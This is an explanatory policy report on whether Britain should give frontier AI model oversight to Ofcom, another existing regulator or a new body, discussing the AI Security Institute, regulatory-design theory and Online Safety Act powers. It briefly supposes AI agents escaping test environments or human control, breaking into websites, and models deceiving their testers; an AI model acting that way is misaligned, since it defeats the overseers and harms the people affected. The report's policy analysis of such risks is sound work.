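# Assigning frontier AI oversight to an existing UK regulator such as Ofcom

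## Frontier AI oversight in Britain and the bodies that could take it on

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, most with headquarters in the United States or China. Customers can use the same model to draft contracts or write software, and a criminal might use it to look for weaknesses in a hospital's computer network. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by this breadth and adds that the technology's full potential is still unclear. A model at the frontier now will be ordinary in a year or two, so a law on frontier AI needs either a threshold that someone keeps up to date or a regulator with the discretion to decide which models count.

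Britain has no regulator for the companies that build frontier AI models. If Parliament decides to regulate them, it could set up a new statutory body or give the work to an existing regulator such as Ofcom, which regulates communications. The choice depends on how far experience in other fields carries over to AI, how soon each arrangement could start work, whether the new role would distract an existing regulator from its other duties, and whether any candidate has staff who can assess a frontier model.

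### What oversight would involve

Overseeing a frontier developer involves a few distinct powers, and a body could hold some of them without the rest. One is the power to compel access, which would let a regulator require a developer to hand over a model for testing before public release and specify what kind of access is enough. Testers given only the finished product see roughly what a customer sees. Switching off the safeguards or reading the company's own test records would let them find out what the model would do if those safeguards failed.

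Access matters because somebody has to check developers' safety claims. Developers publish their own safety assessments, stating for instance that a model gives no serious help to a person making a biological weapon. To check such a claim, a regulator would have to repeat the tests, design harder ones, or review the company's evidence with staff who can judge the quality of its experiments.

Receiving incident reports is closer to the ordinary work of regulators. The law would define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and name the body that receives the report. Most of the difficulty is in the definition. A near miss inside a company's own systems may reveal more about a model than a small public failure, and the company has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

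The strongest power is to delay or stop a release, and its value depends on the kind of model. When a company runs a model on its own servers, a regulator can order it to withdraw the service after launch. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and nobody can recall the copies, so a stop order achieves very little unless it comes before release.

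All four powers appear among the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified in Britain's arrangements. The committee also listed weak controls on how companies use models internally before release, the lack of an agreed definition of acceptable risk, and poor protection for whistleblowers. Some of these gaps would not need a regulator, since Parliament can define a risk threshold and courts can settle liability. The remaining work needs two different kinds of staff. Testing a model takes machine-learning engineers, while enforcing a reporting duty or a stop order takes investigators, lawyers and a procedure that can withstand an appeal. Much of the argument about institutions is over whether one body should employ both groups.

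British regulators already oversee many uses of AI through point-of-use regulation, in which each sector's regulator covers the AI applied in that sector. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, and the maker of an AI diagnostic tool answers to the medicines and medical devices regulator. This approach draws on what regulators know about their sectors, such as what an unfair loan decision looks like. It works less well when the fault lies in the model itself. A hospital that buys an AI service, for example, cannot inspect how the developer trained it. Some incidents may not belong to any sector, such as when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, leaves a company's test environment and breaks into somebody else's website.

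Model-level regulation places duties on a model's developer, whatever anyone later uses the model for. A country can combine it with point-of-use regulation. Nearly all the disagreement over a British frontier regulator concerns the model level, where no British body has a general remit.

### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the nearest thing Britain has to a model-level overseer. It is a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it in 2025. It employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to a written statement that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made to the Commons on 12 October (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Narayan told MPs that AISI was then evaluating the latest generation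 of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to find risks early and test safeguards. AISI also builds its own tests. Two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

AISI has no regulatory powers. It cannot compel companies to share their models or to report when something goes wrong. If its scientists find a dangerous weakness and the company disagrees about how serious it is, the company still decides whether to release the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also noted that AISI "is not a regulator", while praising the quality of its work.

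Narayan's October statement to the Commons offers some evidence that AISI's access is fragile. Ministers had spent "the last few weeks" working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. Narayan presented this as a success, and it was, but a government that could count on access would not need weeks to secure it. Washington's involvement also suggests that the decision does not rest with the companies alone. Still, the voluntary system has produced real testing of current models for three years, and a company may well show more to a tester that cannot fine it. Officials worry that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. That worry counts against every option below, though perhaps not equally.

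### The candidates

Ofcom regulates television and radio, telecoms, the radio spectrum and post. The Online Safety Act 2023 greatly expanded its remit by making it the regulator of user-to-user, search and pornography services. Some AI products fall under the Act, but Ofcom has no general authority over the companies that develop AI models.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law across the economy, and since January 2025 it has been able to set conduct rules for the largest technology firms. Its staff are familiar with the businesses of several frontier developers and their investors. But the danger that a model might help someone build a weapon is well outside its purpose of protecting competition and consumers.

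The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a voluntary forum of four regulators: Ofcom, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Its members share information and run joint projects on digital matters, including AI. The forum has no powers of its own over companies.

The remaining candidate is a new statutory body, which Parliament would have to create. Parliament could design it around frontier models from the start, with whatever powers, funding and pay scales the job seemed to need. It could also build the body out of AISI, whose staff already test these models.

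### Three ways to arrange the work

Parliament could pass a law giving an existing regulator responsibility for overseeing frontier AI. The regulator would keep its board, its legal department and its experience of investigating reluctant companies, and would add a division for AI. It would have to hire or borrow people who can evaluate models.

Supporters of using an existing regulator expect it to shorten setup time, the period between the government's announcement of a regulatory function and the first duty that the regulator can enforce. Most of the saving comes after the law passes, because ministers do not have to appoint a board or find a chief executive before anyone can begin drafting rules. Much less time is saved before then, because ministers still have to settle the policy and find room for a bill in Parliament's timetable.

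The usual concern about giving frontier AI oversight to an existing regulator is mandate creep, in which a regulator's duties grow beyond its original purpose and it may lose focus. Its board would have to divide its attention between frontier AI and existing responsibilities such as broadband prices or supermarket mergers. A crisis in one of those older areas could easily pull senior staff away from AI.

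Under the new-body option, Parliament would create a statutory regulator whose only or main job is AI. Its leaders could not shift their attention to another field, and they could recruit for technical skill from the start. However, they would have no precedents or court record when they began regulating some of the richest companies in the world. If Parliament converted AISI into the regulator, the new body would start with expertise, but its relationship with developers would change immediately, because the scientists whom companies now invite in would become officials with the power to penalise those companies.

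The split model is meant to avoid that change. AISI would keep testing models, and a separate regulator, new or existing, would enforce the law. Ofcom could therefore enforce the law without employing a large team of model evaluators, which answers one of the main objections to choosing it.

Problems arise when the regulator has to rely on AISI's work. If AISI's scientists concluded that a model was unsafe, the regulator ordered a delay and the developer appealed, the regulator would have to defend in court a judgement it had not made, using evidence that AISI may have obtained under a promise of confidentiality. Parliament would have to legislate for the two bodies to share information and decide which of them could compel access. Companies might also stop treating AISI as a friendly tester once its findings could lead to a fine, even if the two bodies were formally separate.

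The DRCF does not fit neatly into any of these arrangements. As a voluntary forum, it could help an enforcer coordinate with other regulators, but Parliament could not give it the power to stop a release without also making it a legal body. Giving it a statute, staff and powers of its own would amount to creating a new body.

### Government policy from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It decided against a single AI regulator, arguing that one would cause confusion and cut across the work of existing regulators. Instead, it set out five general principles, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. That November, Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models,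 and the government launched the institute that became AISI. At the end of 2023, the institute could test models but had no regulatory powers, and existing regulators had no remit for models.

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding, model-level regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but left open who would enforce it. The party won the election that July, and Keir Starmer became prime minister.

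In June 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to assign oversight of AI to an existing regulator or establish a new one. Lord Vallance, a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied on 2 July. Vallance (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that existing expert regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. He added that the government was developing separate legislative proposals for "the most powerful AI systems", with a public consultation to follow later that year. He did not say whether an existing regulator or a new one would oversee frontier models.

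The Starmer government never answered it. Its work on compulsory testing, which would have turned the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties, lapsed without producing a law.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and within days abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been handling frontier AI oversight. Sunak had created the department less than three and a half years earlier. Early expert reaction to Burnham's changes was divided, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). Nearly two months later, ministers admitted in a letter that they had yet to allocate a few policy areas and that some staff still did not know where they would work (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

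*Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, transfers AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. Koopman found that AISI belongs to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet there. The Cabinet Office assigned telecoms, media and online safety to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport under Lisa Nandy, without naming Ofcom. Since those subjects make up most of Ofcom's work, Nandy's department is almost certainly its sponsor.

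Sponsorship matters because the sponsoring department handles a regulator's senior appointments and leads on the legislation that governs it. If Parliament chose a split model with Ofcom as enforcer, the tester would answer to the prime minister's office, while the department for broadcasting and sport would sponsor the enforcer. Choosing the CMA would bring in the business department under Jonathan Reynolds, which is also responsible for AI growth and investment. The DRCF's four members come under three departments, since Nandy has also taken on the Information Commissioner's Office and the Treasury is responsible for the Financial Conduct Authority. A new body could be placed in any department, but the Cabinet Office would have a strong claim because it now houses the AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, which drives the government's overall strategy.

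Ministers sent mixed signals about legislation through the autumn. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Days later, at the Labour Party conference, the minister declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, called this an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which falls well short of a ban. A larger problem for oversight is that a rule about training in Britain does not cover models that companies train in California and sell in London.

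By 12 October the tone had changed again. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The minister recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate to enforce them, initially with four inspectors. This is a good argument for an institution with powers and expertise, but Narayan did not propose one for frontier AI.

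The government then tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and protects essential services such as energy and drinking water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was tabled on 19 October to improve the government's understanding of AI-related cyber incidents, with consultation and secondary legislation to come later. Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to it. Smith argues that if an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect it and require tests wherever it is based. Much would depend on the secondary legislation, but if Smith is even partly right, Britain could acquire some powers over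 AI models through a cyber security law before anyone has decided which body should regulate frontier developers.

On 6 December 2026, Constantin reported that Reynolds, the business secretary, had rejected both a new law to regulate frontier AI and a legal requirement for independent testing before release, for fear of losing access to the most advanced models.

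## Arguments from the theory of regulatory design

Reynolds's refusal to legislate postpones the choice of regulator. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have long argued over whether legislators should give a new task to an existing agency or create a new one. Most of their work is American, and it rarely gives a clear answer. Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed it in *Structuring Regulators* and concluded that every design involves a trade-off. The research is most useful for working out which facts about Britain would favour one option over the other.

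### The argument for extending an existing regulator

The case for giving frontier AI to a body such as Ofcom rests on these premises:

1. Enforcing a law on AI developers is largely ordinary legal and investigative work, such as demanding documents, interviewing staff and defending decisions on appeal.
2. An existing regulator already has people who do that work, and a record that makes companies take its warnings seriously.
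3. Each additional regulator creates another boundary across which officials must share information and decide who takes the lead.

If all of this is right, a given budget would buy more oversight, and buy it sooner, at an existing regulator.

How far the first premise holds depends on the powers Parliament grants. Ofcom's experience would carry over well to enforcing a reporting duty, but much less well to judging whether a developer's tests could detect a dangerous capability. Carrigan and Poole found that combining missions lets an agency pool information and avoid duplicated work, but that it can lose these gains by putting the missions into separate divisions. An AI division with its own lawyers, computer systems and office would share rather little with the rest of Ofcom.

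A regulator's reputation also carries over unevenly to a new field. Carrigan and Poole recount how Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture around 1900, gathered evidence that adulterants in food and medicine were harmful and built a public movement around it. Congress responded with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which gave the department broad new powers. Wiley's success partly supports extending an existing regulator's remit, because he achieved it inside an old department with many other concerns. But his authority came from his expertise in chemistry. A developer might fear Ofcom's fines and still give little weight to its opinion of an AI model.

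*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives some support to the premise about boundaries. "Shared regulatory space" is their term for any area in which legislators have given several agencies the same function, or separate parts of a larger one. For instance, fifteen US federal agencies help regulate food safety. The Agriculture Department covers meat and poultry, while the Food and Drug Administration covers most other food. Such arrangements produce disputes over jurisdiction, conflicting rules for companies and confusion about which agency to blame.

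Freeman and Rossi doubt, however, that merging agencies solves the problem. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, yet disputes persisted over who was responsible for drug trafficking and immigration. The merger had brought many of the boundaries between agencies inside one organisation. Giving Ofcom oversight of frontier AI would bring one boundary inside Ofcom, the one between AI models and online safety. The boundaries with data protection, finance, medicine and competition would remain, as they would for a new body.

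Giving two regulators overlapping duties can also protect against one of them failing to act. If the regulator of offshore drilling fails to enforce a safety standard, a Coast Guard inspector may still find the fault on the rig. A separate AI regulator would give Britain some of this protection if Ofcom were passive, but only where their duties overlapped.

### The argument for a new body and the multitask problem

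Supporters of a new body can reason like this:

1. The leaders of an agency with several duties tend to favour those whose results ministers and the public can see.
2. The results of frontier AI oversight are hard to see, because a year without a disaster may reflect good regulation or luck.
3. Inside an existing regulator, frontier AI would therefore lose staff and attention to older duties.
4. A body with one clear objective has no older duty to favour, and specialists prefer to work where their subject is the main business.

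The first of these premises comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a principal, such as an employer, gives an agent several tasks but can measure only some of the results. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity or creative thinking, which the test does not measure.

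In their model, the agent chooses how much effort t to put into each task, at a personal cost C(t). The principal gains B(t) but bases pay on signals of performance, x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the part that depends on effort and ε is random error. If pay is a fixed sum plus a reward α for each unit of signal, the agent chooses t to maximise α·μ(t) − C(t), which does not include B, the true value of the work. The multitask problem arises when all the tasks draw on the same limited effort, because a stronger reward for the measured task then pulls effort away from the unmeasured one.

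Parliament does not pay regulators by results, but it can praise them, summon them to hearings or cut their budgets. Suppose a regulator has ten teams and two duties, handling telecoms complaints and overseeing frontier AI. The first team assigned to either duty produces 10 units of public benefit, the second 9, the third 8 and so on. Ministers can see all the benefit of complaints work but only a fifth of that from AI oversight, and the board assigns its teams to maximise the total benefit ministers can see.

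| Arrangement | Teams on complaints | Teams on AI | Visible results | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator, even division | 5 | 5 | 48 | 80 |
| One regulator, board maximises visible results | 9 | 1 | 56 | 64 |
| As above, but half the benefit of AI work is visible | 7 | 3 | 62.5 | 76 |
| Two regulators, duplicated overheads take two teams | 4 | 4 | 40.8 | 68 |
| Two regulators, duplicated overheads take three teams | 4 | 3 | 39.4 | 61 |

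Left to itself, the board puts nine teams on complaints and one on AI. Compared with an even division, the board gains 8 units of visible results while the public loses 16 units of actual benefit. This can happen even if nobody on the board is lazy or hostile to AI oversight. Two regulators do better than the distorted single one if duplicated overheads take two of the ten teams, and worse if they take three. Either way, their visible results look poor, so a minister who relied on the published figures would probably conclude that the split had been a mistake.

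A new body is one of several remedies. If ministers could see half the benefit of AI work, the board would assign three teams to it and recover most of the loss. Parliament could also reserve five teams for AI by law, which would produce the full 80 units with a single regulator. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that when an employee's performance is hard to measure, an employer can restrict the employee's other activities instead of offering rewards.

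Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that when tasks are divided between two agents, each task should be one agent's responsibility, with the easily measured tasks grouped in one job and the rest in the other. Taken literally, this would keep frontier AI oversight, which is hard to measure, away from a regulator that handles complaints. But the result assumes that the tasks compete for attention. If doing one task makes the other easier, the theory favours keeping them together. A lawyer who has investigated a search company probably learns something useful for investigating an AI developer, which may be the same firm, but an engineer who tests models gains very little from working near a broadcasting team.

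A new body with a single objective could still face competing priorities. Some of a specialist AI regulator's tasks would be easy to count, such as penalising late incident reports, and others would be hard to judge, such as deciding whether a developer's tests would catch a dangerous capability. It could drift towards paperwork even without older duties competing for its attention. Its objective might also contain conflicting aims, as at the US Food and Drug Administration, which must keep unsafe drugs off the market and bring good ones to patients quickly. AISI hired its specialists while it was part of a government department, which suggests that a distinct unit with a clear purpose can attract them without being a separate regulator.

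A new body with a narrow remit would also risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Economists worry about capture when a regulator deals with a handful of rich companies and almost nobody else, as this one would. Freeman and Rossi note that spreading authority across agencies makes capture harder, because lobbyists have to influence more of them. Still, systematic evidence on capture is thin, and the risk would be a weak reason on its own to reject a specialist regulator.

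### What research on agencies with several goals found

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the multitask problem to US federal agencies and concluded that they systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones, even when the agency shares the legislature's aims and no industry has captured it. Some observers accused the US Forest Service, for example, of putting timber production ahead of other duties, such as protecting wildlife.

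An agency could correct the bias by finding better measures. Biber doubts that many will, partly because some goals are hard to measure (rare animals are hard to count) and partly because an agency's history and its staff's professional outlook make it less likely to try. Legislators can take back the power to decide, split the agency or order it to develop better measures. They can also appoint a second agency to comment on the first one's decisions or veto them. Stronger checks protect the neglected goal better but cause more litigation and delay.

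The usual fear about mandate creep is that an old duty will crowd out the new one, but a new duty can also damage the old, as Carrigan and Poole illustrate with the US Social Security Administration. The agency began by paying people benefits they were owed. When Congress later told it to assess disability claims, its staff had to become much more adversarial towards the public, which seriously affected the agency's culture. The multitask problem can harm either duty, depending on which results people can see and care about. After a frightening AI incident, ministers might demand so much of Ofcom's AI division that its work on post or broadband suffered. Ofcom's duties have already grown well beyond broadcasting and telecoms, and it could suffer either kind of harm at different times.

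The broadest statistical evidence comes from *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017), which compares a large set of US federal agencies. It finds that regulators with important non-regulatory functions, such as collecting revenue or selling drilling rights, generally perform worse than other agencies, partly because their staff are less sure how their work serves the agency's goals. Ofcom's duties are mostly regulatory, so this finding applies to it only loosely. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) is more relevant. It finds that US agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to need to take conflicting stances towards the people or companies they deal with. By that standard, the CMA looks riskier than Ofcom because it wants new firms to be able to challenge the leading developers, while safety rules may well raise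 the cost of entering the market. Ofcom would mostly deal with technology companies as an enforcer, both in its existing work and in AI oversight.

Carrigan also found that combining even conflicting goals in one agency can be better than dividing them between agencies. His main case study is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated US offshore drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), critics had alleged that the agency previously responsible for collecting this revenue neglected it in favour of science. The new service therefore ran revenue collection from Colorado and based most of its regulatory work near the Gulf of Mexico. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many people blamed the combination of missions, and the government split the service into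 three.

Carrigan disputes much of that diagnosis. The revenue staff worked so separately from the regulators that they could hardly have corrupted them, and the main harm from the separation was poor revenue collection. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's review of the book, the greater danger came from the link between leasing and safety. Staff on those two missions worked closely together, and for 15 years they faced political and public pressure to expand drilling. Separating an AI division from the rest of Ofcom would probably have the same mixed effect, protecting the division's focus but losing some of the shared expertise that made Ofcom attractive. A new regulator would not need this internal separation, but it would still face political pressure.

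### Whom to regulate, and who should do it

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), Oliver Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, considers a rule that models must resist jailbreaking. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, usually through carefully worded instructions. The government could impose this requirement once, on the frontier companies, or thousands of times, on the intermediaries that build products on those companies' models.

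A developer decides how to train a model and which safeguards to build in. An intermediary usually reaches the model over the internet and can add its own filter, but it cannot retrain the model or inspect its weaknesses. A duty works best when it falls on the party able to carry it out, so the duty to assess a model belongs with its developer. If five developers supplied 3,000 British intermediaries, five assessments would replace 3,000 of much the same systems, although every new model would need a fresh assessment.

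*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper by the Tony Blair Institute and several academics, points out that many risks still depend on how a firm builds a model into a larger system, who uses it and for what. A bank that connects a chatbot to customers' accounts creates a danger that the developer could not have tested for. Ritchie accepts this and wants model-level rules in addition to point-of-use regulation, much as cars must have seatbelts and drivers must obey speed limits.

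This is a good case for model-level regulation, and it counts against leaving each sector's regulator to write its own rules for models, but it does not establish which body should regulate them. The saving comes from the small number of companies that receive the rule, and Ofcom could send it to five developers as easily as a new body could. Ritchie calls for a new, dedicated regulator, but gives largely political reasons for making it new, chiefly that it would visibly symbolise a government putting the public first.

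### Separating the tester from the enforcer

Ritchie and the Tony Blair Institute disagree about who should enforce the law, but both want AISI kept out of enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute recommends making AISI a legally independent, purely technical body, because becoming a regulator would undermine industry's trust in it. Existing regulators would enforce the law at first, and a new or adapted one might take over later. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the institute's paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it, and developers have an interest in being tested by a body that cannot fine them. Ritchie is much keener on regulation but also worries that companies might stop sharing concerns with AISI if a regulator could use those concerns as evidence.

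Research on conflicting stances supports separating AISI's testing from enforcement. Turning AISI's testers into enforcers would change their job much as disability claims changed the job of social security officials. The US has also divided the enforcement of single laws between bodies. For example, one agency sets and enforces workplace safety standards while a separate commission hears employers' challenges, and Freeman and Rossi treat this separation as deliberate and useful. But its purpose is impartial judgement. Separating AISI would be meant to keep companies sharing information, so its value depends on how they actually behave.

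The drawback of separating the enforcer from AISI is that the enforcer must find a source of evidence. It could repeat AISI's tests with its own engineers, which would duplicate scarce staff, or use AISI's findings, which would put companies' trust in AISI at risk. Alternatively, AISI could develop the test methods and developers or outside auditors could run most of the tests, which is close to what the Tony Blair Institute proposes. The regulator could then act on those results without seeing anything a company had shown AISI in private.

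Ritchie would address this with strict limits on what AISI may pass to the regulator. Ritchie argues that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago, and that companies already trust AISI not to share confidential information with the CMA and Ofcom. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because neither regulator has general authority over frontier models, so a company has less to lose if they obtain its information. Companies would find the limits much harder to trust once the regulator could delay a release.

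Limits on what AISI could share with the regulator would also matter most in the worst cases. Suppose AISI learned in confidence that a model could give serious help to somebody building a biological weapon, and the developer intended to release it anyway. Under a strict limit, AISI could not warn the regulator, which would have the power to act. Parliament could write an exception for grave risks, but companies would see that it covered the findings they most wanted to keep private, and some would probably show AISI less.

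Unlike Ritchie, the Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to have a mandate to share relevant findings with regulators for clearly defined purposes. It also wants AISI to report publicly on whether developers comply, and suggests that, for a time, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence. AISI could not fine developers itself, but an unfavourable report could lead directly to a fine, so a developer's lawyers would deal with AISI cautiously. Ritchie's proposal better protects AISI's access but leaves the regulator knowing less.

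A duty to consult AISI would not avoid the difficulty. Under the US Endangered Species Act, agencies must consult federal wildlife officials before major projects that could threaten protected species. Freeman and Rossi explain that an agency may formally reject the advice but risks penalties and defeat in court by doing so, so the advice often works as a veto. If a British regulator had to seek AISI's opinion before ordering a delay, judges would ask for its reasons if it departed from that opinion, and AISI could end up making the decision without being accountable for it.

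The value of separation depends on how long voluntary access would last without a regulator. Ministers fear losing that access if they legislate. Ritchie expects companies to have less reason to cooperate as models become more dangerous, even without legislation, partly because ignoring a warning from AISI could expose them to negligence claims. If Ritchie is right, Parliament would be protecting a source of information that was already shrinking, and a legal power to compel access would be more valuable than AISI's good relations with developers.

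### What theory cannot show

None of this research measures how much of a communications regulator's legal and investigative skill would carry over to frontier AI, or how many staff a second organisation would need for its own overheads. Those quantities determine the result of the comparison in the numerical example, and estimating them requires evidence about particular regulators. The general association Carrigan finds between many goals and poor performance also cannot predict what one more duty would do to Ofcom. Legislators do not assign duties at random, and agencies that collect many of them may have had harder work from the start.

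Theory also offers little guidance about time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent in an existing organisation chooses its effort once, so the model leaves out setup time. The theory doesn't account for political masters who disagree, either. Biber treats Congress as the only principal to keep the analysis manageable, whereas AISI and Ofcom come under different departments.

Expertise is the largest gap in the multitask argument, which concerns where an agency directs its effort and assumes that this effort produces results. A regulator could give frontier AI its full attention and still approve a dangerous model because nobody on its staff could tell that the developer's tests were too easy.

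## What existing statutes let regulators require of AI developers

Ofcom has strong legal powers over technology companies, but they apply to online services that people in Britain use, and a frontier model is not in itself a service. Data protection law applies only where a company handles personal data, competition law mostly concerns market power, and cyber security law covers essential services such as electricity and hospitals. A developer can fall under all of these laws for some part of its business and still have no legal duty to show that its newest model is safe. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that the law does not target the companies that create AI systems, and that those companies are far too free to pass liability on to the firms that deploy their systems.

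### Which services the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act covers user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. On a user-to-user service, such as a social network, users can come across content that other users have made, uploaded or shared. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The company can be based anywhere. A user-to-user or search service is covered if it has a significant number of users in Britain or targets the British market, or if people in Britain can use it and it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

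Whether the Act applies to a chatbot depends on the chatbot's features. A chatbot that answers one person's questions in private, using only what it learned in training, probably falls outside the Act. If the operator adds live web search, the chatbot is likely to count as a search service. If users can design their own chatbot characters and share them with others, it becomes a user-to-user service. Images and videos that a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026).

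Whether the Act applies does not depend on how capable a model is. The Act can cover a weak model that summarises web pages, but it does not cover even the most powerful model in the world if that model answers from its training alone.

Under the Online Safety Act, the provider of a covered service must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it, with further duties if children are likely to use the service. It must also repeat the assessment before making a significant change to the service's design, which could well include replacing the model behind a search chatbot. This duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring a safety assessment before release. But the assessment covers only illegal content and harm to children, so a provider could complete it properly without checking whether the new model can deceive its testers or break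 out of a secure computer system.

### What Ofcom can demand

Ofcom's main tool for investigation is the information notice. Under section 100 of the Act, Ofcom can require a provider to hand over any information Ofcom needs for its online safety work, and to generate information that does not yet exist. It can also require the provider to let Ofcom staff watch remotely, in real time, while the service's algorithms operate or the provider runs a test that Ofcom has specified. This already gives Ofcom a limited power to test AI. It could, for example, make a search company run dangerous prompts through its chatbot while Ofcom's engineers watched.

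Ofcom can also demand information from anyone who appears to have what it needs, not just providers. If a covered chatbot ran on another company's model, Ofcom could send that company a notice asking how the model's safeguards worked. Ofcom's power to watch tests is narrower and would not normally cover a company that only supplied the model.

Ofcom can obtain outside expertise through a skilled person's report. It appoints a specialist, or makes the provider appoint one Ofcom has approved, and the provider pays. This could make up for some of Ofcom's lack of model evaluators, though the report must concern a provider's compliance with the Online Safety Act or the risk that it will not comply. Ofcom can also interview staff and enter premises. Failing to comply with an information notice is a criminal offence, and a senior manager named by the company as responsible for its response may be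 personally liable.

If a provider breaches its duties, Ofcom can order it to fix the breach and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court for a service restriction order, which requires businesses such as payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with the service. If that would not be enough, the court can make an access restriction order, which requires internet providers or app stores to block the service in Britain. These orders give Ofcom some leverage over companies with no office or assets in the country. They are less useful against a model that is not yet on sale, because there is nothing to block, or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

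### Why a model developer may owe no duty

The Online Safety Act places its duties on the provider of a service. The provider of a user-to-user service is whoever controls who can use it, and the provider of a search service is whoever controls the operation of the search engine. These definitions work well for a social network, which one company usually builds and runs, but less well for AI products, which often involve several companies.

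Suppose a start-up in Leeds pays a developer in California for access to a model and builds an app on which users share AI characters. The start-up decides who can open an account, so it is the provider and owes the duties, while the developer has supplied a component. Ofcom could require the developer to answer questions about the model and penalise it for refusing, but could not fine it for supplying a model that was easy to misuse or order it to retrain the model. Ofcom could make the start-up act, and the start-up could add a filter or change supplier.

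A company that only trains a model is less likely to be covered by the Online Safety Act, because it has no service and no users. A company that publishes open weights probably owes no duty for the model either. The website that hosts the download may be a user-to-user service, because its users upload and share files, but the weights of an ordinary model are not illegal content.

Most of the leading developers run chatbots that search the web, so Ofcom probably has authority over nearly all of them as providers of a search service. This authority gives Ofcom a reason to know these companies and a lawful way to question them, but it doesn't cover a model that the developer is still training or using only among its own staff.

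### The two Acts of April 2026

Parliament widened the scope for regulating chatbots at the end of April 2026, after Ofcom acknowledged that its powers over the Grok chatbot's image tool were inadequate. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, this lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act by secondary legislation to reduce the risk of harm to people in Britain from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist priority offences. These are the crimes that the Act treats as most serious online, including terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers can use this power to cover any internet service that can produce AI-generated content.

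This largely removes the law's accidental distinction between chatbots with a search feature and those without one. It could also cover some developers that sell access to a model, since that access is usually an internet service too. Ministers would write the regulations, and Ofcom would presumably enforce them with its existing notices and fines. The government could therefore have Ofcom start supervising some risks from frontier models without a new Act, which would save considerable setup time.

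Section 216A could support only part of a frontier regime. A model that gave someone instructions for making a weapon for a terrorist attack might fall within it, because terrorism offences are on the priority list. Hacking offences under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 were not on that list when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. An AI agent that escaped human control without producing illegal content or helping anyone commit a priority offence would fall outside the purpose of the power. An unreleased model that nobody outside the company could use would also fall outside it.

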